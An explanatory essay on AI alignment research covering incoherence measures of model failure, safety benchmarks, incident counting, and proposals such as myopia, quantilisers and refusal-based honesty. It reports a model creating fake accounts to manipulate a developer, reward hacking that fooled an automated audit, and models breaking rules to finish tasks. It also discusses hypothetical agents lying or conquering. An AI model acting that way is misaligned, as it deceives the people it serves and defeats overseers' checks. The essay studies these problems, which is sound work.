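Future models might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different and senseless each time. The argument about means-end reasoning is mainly a warning about the first kind. In January 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues published "The Hot Mess of AI", which examines which kind becomes more common as models improve.

They borrowed a standard tool from statistics. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average squared error has two parts:

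error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define a model's *incoherence* as the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose Rosa wants her greenhouse at 20 °C. One controller always sets it to 23 °C, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. Another sets it to 17 °C half of the time and 23 °C the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its mean squared error is also 9. The first controller has an incoherence of 0 and behaves as if it had a slightly wrong goal. The second is a "hot mess" with an incoherence of 1, because all of its error comes from variance.

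The researchers applied this idea to reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI and to the open Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point on a curve, a task for which they knew the right goal exactly.

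Their most robust finding was that failures became less consistent as models reasoned or acted for longer, which held in every task and frontier model they measured. This makes sense if each step adds a little randomness that later steps don't correct. It fits poorly with the idea of a model that pursues a wrong goal more single-mindedly the longer it thinks.

Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were often as inconsistent as smaller ones, or more so. In the small networks trained to search, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and suggest paying more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals during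 training.

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases where larger models were less consistent, and that errors on exam questions are poor evidence about a future system's goals. Another drawback is that incoherence is defined as the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when a model improves. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a new one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although the new model has both lower bias and lower variance.

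The measure is especially misleading for rare misconduct. Score each run as 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, where the right answer is always 0. If misbehaviour happens with probability *p*, then

bias² + variance = p² + p(1 − p) = p

and incoherence is p(1 − p) ÷ p, or 1 − p. For the AISI runs, *p* is about 0.21, so the incoherence would be 79 per cent. Yet a model that sets up fake accounts to win a developer's approval is hardly flailing about. Its plan within that run was quite coherent. It was just a plan that the model adopted in some runs and not in others. A model that misbehaved in one run in a million would have an incoherence of almost 100 per cent, however cunning that one run was.

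The paper gives good evidence that today's models don't fail in the same way every time, which counts against a fixed hidden goal that appears in every run. It gives much less evidence about whether a single failure can be purposeful, which the incidents suggest is possible.

### Comparing one generation with the next

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of language models. Scores on several popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore make a model more knowledgeable and present the result as progress on safety. Other safety measures didn't improve with capability or got worse, such as those for knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

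Those models were far weaker than the ones of 2026 and mostly answered questions instead of acting, so the particular correlations are out of date, but the difficulty they revealed remains. A model that makes fewer false statements about its own work may be more honest, or it may just have more successes to report.

Safety training is a larger complication. The third claim is most interesting as a prediction about what happens when the amount of safety effort is fixed, but that effort has changed. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times after seeing what the early versions did, and the final version was much better behaved. This shows that the remedies worked, but not how the model would have behaved without them or how much more work they took than the remedies for its predecessor.

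Incident counts have a similar problem because they depend on how hard people look. The January incident involving Opus 4.6 came to light only in August, after the company had begun searching old records. A chart of disclosures by month would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, partly because of that search.

Rates can also differ simply because researchers count different things. Anthropic reports workarounds per completion, while AISI counted whole runs. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one run. If each had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of containing a workaround, a run of 500 would have almost a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one:

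1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049

Neither number is wrong, but comparing 0.01 per cent with AISI's 21 per cent would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two settings.

The usual tests can't find some faults. Anthropic's automated audit, in which one AI model questions another, has trouble imitating very long sessions on a real network, where Mythos Preview's worst behaviour occurred. Anthropic also trained an Opus model that hacked its rewards, and the audit gave it a slightly better overall score. An improvement of a few points between two generations may therefore mean very little if the faults that matter are ones the tests miss.

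Good behaviour by past models is weaker evidence about the next model when that model is very different. Anthropic bases its confidence partly on earlier models having shown no dangerous, consistent goals in wide use. In its April risk update, it gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases.

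Outsiders have had limited means of checking any of this. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how open and verifiable the documents are, not the models. The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for later reviews.

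## Can means-end reasoning be limited or reshaped to make it safe?

When Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer, it was looking for a means to the end its testers had set. A human security tester with the same assignment would also have looked for means, but would probably have ruled that one out. This suggests that the trouble comes from one form of means-end reasoning, in which the agent looks as far ahead as it likes, considers any kind of action, and takes whichever scores best. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* expresses the hope that people can find other forms that are easier to align.

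### A robot that knows only the kitchen

The essay's example is an AI that makes coffee. With no limit on its planning, it might try to secure its coffee by interfering with the global supply chain. Its designers could limit how far ahead it looks, what it can spend or which part of the world it deals with.

Researchers call a short time horizon *myopia*. Suppose a coffee-making robot counts only the cups it will make in the next few hours. It could stop work to descale its machine or to take over the café next door, and either would let it make more cups afterwards.

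| Project | Hours without coffee | Cups an hour afterwards | Worthwhile if the robot looks ahead more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descale the machine | 1 | 12 | 6 hours |
| Take over the café | 5 | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| Take over the café (more capable robot) | 1 | 30 | 1.5 hours |

With a horizon of seven hours, the first robot descales its machine without taking over the café. With a horizon of five hours, it does neither. No horizon works for the more capable robot, because any horizon long enough for descaling is also long enough for taking over the café. A fixed horizon gives less protection as a robot learns to do more in an hour.

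In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith suggests that fairly myopic AIs could still do valuable work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour. He accepts that people will also want AIs that pursue results over several years, but sees much less commercial demand for an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe.

A budget of £5 and a minute of computing time would stop the robot from buying up the world's beans or searching through a billion plans, but it would also stop the robot from replacing a broken grinder. And a budget limits only the resources that someone tracks, so a persuasive robot might get a visitor to spend £500 on its behalf.

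Confining the robot to the kitchen blocks any plan that involves the supply chain, but then it can't order beans when the jar is empty. If it can't reason about the world outside, it can't avoid doing harm there. It might let the sink overflow because its model doesn't include the flat downstairs. A robot that knew about the flat could prevent the flood, but it could also work out that the people who come in for coffee can do things for it outside the kitchen.

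These limits suit small jobs, where most of the actions they rule out are unnecessary. But they would prevent an AI that runs a company from doing much of the work its owner wants done.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted list

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantiliser*, which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the person might take.

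Suppose a careful human planner might write any of 10,000 equally likely delivery plans for Rosa, and one of them triggers the bug that makes her accounting software record a cost of zero. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 keeps the best 100 plans and picks one at random, so it triggers the bug only one time in 100.

The general guarantee works in the same way. Keeping a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each surviving action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, then

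expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

With *q* = 0.01 and a baseline harm of 0.0001, the expected harm is at most 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best strategy among those with the same limit on harm.

The guarantee depends on a trustworthy distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that nobody knows how to write one down, so the natural substitute is a model trained on what people do. Any mistakes in that model become part of the baseline.

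Hidden benefits can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, so the distribution looks harmless, but the harmful half might score best. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilising offers the best guarantee when hidden effects can be very bad but only moderately good. If neither harms nor benefits are limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

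The bound also applies only to a single choice, and small risks add up over many choices. Multi-step plans can be far worse, because an agent that quantilises each of ten steps separately could make a particular sequence up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as a person would. It can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans, but then it needs a trusted distribution of them.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. People demonstrated each task, and the quantilisers learned from the demonstrations that scored best on the misleading reward. In one task, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. An agent trained only to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, an agent trained the same way trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced and scored indefinitely.

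The quantilisers did better than the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the jumping task, with *q* at 0.01, but did slightly worse than imitation on the other two, so most of the benefit came from staying close to what people did. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also concludes that a quantilising agent may give up a lot of observed reward but often earns more true reward.

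Greater capability doesn't weaken the bound, because the bound depends only on *q* and the trusted distribution. But keeping the guarantee limits how useful the quantiliser can be. If the baseline harm of 0.0001 is a chance of catastrophe, the bound reaches 100 per cent at *q* = 0.0001, where it guarantees nothing. A quantiliser with a meaningful guarantee can therefore be about as good as the best of several thousand human attempts, which is enough for delivery plans. But if only one human plan in a trillion would cure a certain cancer, the quantiliser would pick that plan at most once in 100 million tries, even at *q* = 0.0001.

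A quantiliser could also hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantiliser would rarely do this because it would be a bizarre thing for a person to do. That argument is weaker if the people it imitates routinely delegate to powerful AI agents. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

### When honesty is the best policy

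Instead of limiting the search, designers could try to make an agent care which means it uses. The essay points out that even purely instrumental reasoners have some reason to care. An agent with limited computing power may do better by following rules or cultivating virtues. An agent that others can trust also gets more cooperation, and being honest is often the easiest way to seem honest.

Suppose Rosa's business AI gains 10 from lying to a supplier if the lie goes undiscovered, but loses 1,000 if the supplier finds out. It can't tell which lies are safe, and suppliers discover 5 per cent of them. Lying is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 on average, so "never lie" is a good rule. A more capable AI can pick occasions when the chance of discovery is only 0.1 per cent. Those lies are worth about +9 each on average, so following the rule would now reduce its profit.

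The essay's reply draws on *functional decision theory*, which tells an agent to ask which decision procedure would be best for every situation of the same kind, instead of which single act is best now. If 1,000 copies of the AI face the same choice and reason alike, they will all lie or all be honest. If they all lie, suppliers have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If suppliers would then refuse to deal with any of the copies, honesty is again the better choice.

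This argument is good when many copies of a system share a reputation and someone can check what they say. But it makes honesty depend on the chance of discovery, which falls as a system gets better at deception. Honesty adopted as a policy is therefore least reliable in the systems that are hardest for people to check.

### Pursuing peace peacefully

The essay's main proposal is about agents that consider how their actions change them. *Embedded Agency* explains the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and never has to think about what the game might do to him. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her actions also affect her future self.

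In the essay's example, Anton can get a free laptop if his current one is at least five years old, but it is only four. If he reasons like Alexei, he compares what lying and honesty would each bring him. If he reasons like Emmy, he also considers that lying today may make him more of a liar tomorrow. If he wants to be an honest person, this gives him a reason to tell the truth.

The author applies the same reasoning to an agent whose goal is world peace. Instrumental convergence suggests it might first conquer the world and then impose peace. An embedded agent would see that conquest could make its later self greedier and more violent, so it might prefer what the author calls "pursuing peace peacefully".

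A simple calculation can test this. Suppose the agent cares about the number of peaceful years in the next 1,000. Treaties and persuasion would bring 800 on average. Conquest would take ten years of war and then bring 990 years of peace, unless the war made the agent too violent to stop, in which case there would be no peaceful years.

- If the chance of that corruption is 50 per cent, conquest brings 495 peaceful years on average, and the agent chooses treaties.
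- If the chance is 5 per cent, conquest brings about 940, and the agent goes to war.

The dividing line is at about 19 per cent. So the agent can have a reason to be peaceful even if it doesn't value its own peaceableness, but only as long as it can't control how war would change it. A more capable agent might control this quite well, for example by having a separate machine fight the war and then switching that machine off. *Embedded Agency* treats keeping one's own goals stable as much the same problem as building a successor that shares them, so an agent that learned to do one might well be able to do the other.

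If the agent objected to violence itself, it would refuse to go to war however capable it was. But then peacefulness would already be one of its ends, and its designers would have had to put it there. The essay comes close to assuming this when it describes a peaceful world as one where everyone uses only peaceful means. Even under that description, an agent that only adds up peaceful years could accept ten violent years to get 990 peaceful ones.

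Concern for one's future self can also preserve bad ends. If Anton wanted laptops and didn't care about honesty, he would have a reason to practise lying. Embeddedness may help an agent keep good ends it already has, but it doesn't give the agent good ends to begin with.

The theory of such agents is also unfinished. Suppose Emmy can take either $5 or $10 and understands her own workings well enough to be certain which she will take. To find the expected value of the other option, she must divide by its probability, which is zero. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple agent that takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. The proof is logically valid, because any statement of the form "if I take the $10, then..." is true of an agent that never takes it. The essay leaves open what embedded reasoning would converge on.

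### Goals that leave room for other goals

John Wentworth and David Lorell think instrumental goals already contain some of the restraint that designers want. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, they imagine a man who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But when he goes out to buy cocoa powder, he takes care not to break the eggs or ruin the oven, because he will need them. A restaurant cook has to be more careful still, because she doesn't know what the next customers will order. She leaves clean plates for the other cooks and puts the eggs back where they can find them.

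Wentworth and Lorell see this as close to *corrigibility*, which roughly means that a system lets people correct or stop it. They suggest building an AI with no final goal. Each of its goals would come with the constraints that instrumental goals normally have, such as acting predictably and not using up what others need. Instrumental convergence would then make the AI safer, because it would leave available the resources that most goals require.

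Max Harms objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicted that an AI without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents who want something else. Wentworth replied that the AI would build them only in ways that didn't interfere with most other goals, and would leave them available for others to use. He also called the idea a "hand-wavy mental picture" that still lacked a formal definition.

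Harms found this version more interesting, but thought that constraints tend to be either brittle or crippling. For example, a rule to do only reversible things either has loopholes or forbids ordinary acts like cracking an egg. He would rather have an AI that stops and asks somebody when it seems to be leaving the normal range, which requires somebody to be in charge.

The larger difficulty is that people need things that most goals don't require. Energy and metal are useful for almost anything, but breathable air and farmland are useful mainly to living things. As another commenter remarked, a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The proposal might work well among AIs that share a task, since their needs are mostly the same. To protect people, somebody would have to specify that human needs count, which is close to giving the AI a final goal. Wentworth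 and Lorell suggested testing the idea by training a system alongside many copies of itself.

### Motives that rule actions out

Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly before he joined Anthropic, partly as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs a mix of strange, inhuman drives, and that powerful AIs with such drives will cause disaster. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have such drives but doubts that disaster follows.

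His main reason is that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or take control from them. They don't need its favourite future to match ours. An AI that wanted to minimise its lies would tell one now to avoid telling five later, but an AI that refuses to lie would not, because its refusal applies to the action it is about to take. This refusal is a stronger form of honesty than Anton's, since he might reasonably tell one lie to become more honest in the long run.

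It also differs from rewarding the AI for honesty. An AI that earned credit for each honest statement might flood Rosa with true but useless messages. A refusal removes the dishonest options and leaves the AI to choose among the rest for other reasons.

Developers who try to teach an AI a limit on its actions could easily teach it a goal instead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, although she may dislike vegetables. A common method of learning from choices would infer that she likes them. The paper proves that this method can learn to reward means as if they were ends when people choose options for their expected consequences. An AI that learned to value honesty this way might pursue it as a goal instead of respecting it as a limit.

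#### Honesty and "schmonesty"

The filter might not need to use human concepts. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout its training but differs in some unusual cases. This would be dangerous if the AI tried to create the most schmonest possible world, because extreme optimisation would exaggerate the difference. But the filter only has to sort options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats. Recognising a cat also requires a less exact concept than designing the most catlike image possible.

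The comparison with cats is incomplete, because ordinary photographs aren't selected to get past a classifier. An AI that also pursues a large profit will search for plans that pass its filter, and may find ones that the filter accepts by mistake. Writers on alignment call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Carlsmith considers the problem one of the two biggest for his approach, and it would affect even an AI with perfectly human concepts.

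Carlsmith's other main problem is how much weight the AI should give to refusing. If the weight is too small, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Anthropic's models showed a milder version of this problem in 2026, when they sometimes broke a rule to finish a user's task. But if the prohibition is absolute, the AI may become useless, since almost anything it does has some tiny chance of breaking the law. Carlsmith prefers a finite weight, which someone then has to set correctly.

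#### How many routes are left?

An AI that is honest only because lying doesn't serve its goals will lie more as it gets better at avoiding detection. An AI that refuses to lie has the advantage that this skill gives it no new reason to lie, but as it becomes more capable, it also finds more ways to reach its goals without lying.

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that an AI would refuse any given route to some forbidden result, independently of the other routes. The chance that it would refuse all of them is about 90 per cent with ten routes and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because an AI that understood why people object to the result could reject most of the routes for that same reason, which an AI relying only on a list of banned actions could not do.

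Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit the routes from outside as well, by controlling what an AI can access. An AI with few routes also has more to lose from a failed attempt, so even an imperfect refusal might be enough to stop it. He is fairly hopeful about this combination for AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help with alignment research. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in superintelligent AIs with strange motives, and he wants the earlier AIs to help people find a better approach first.
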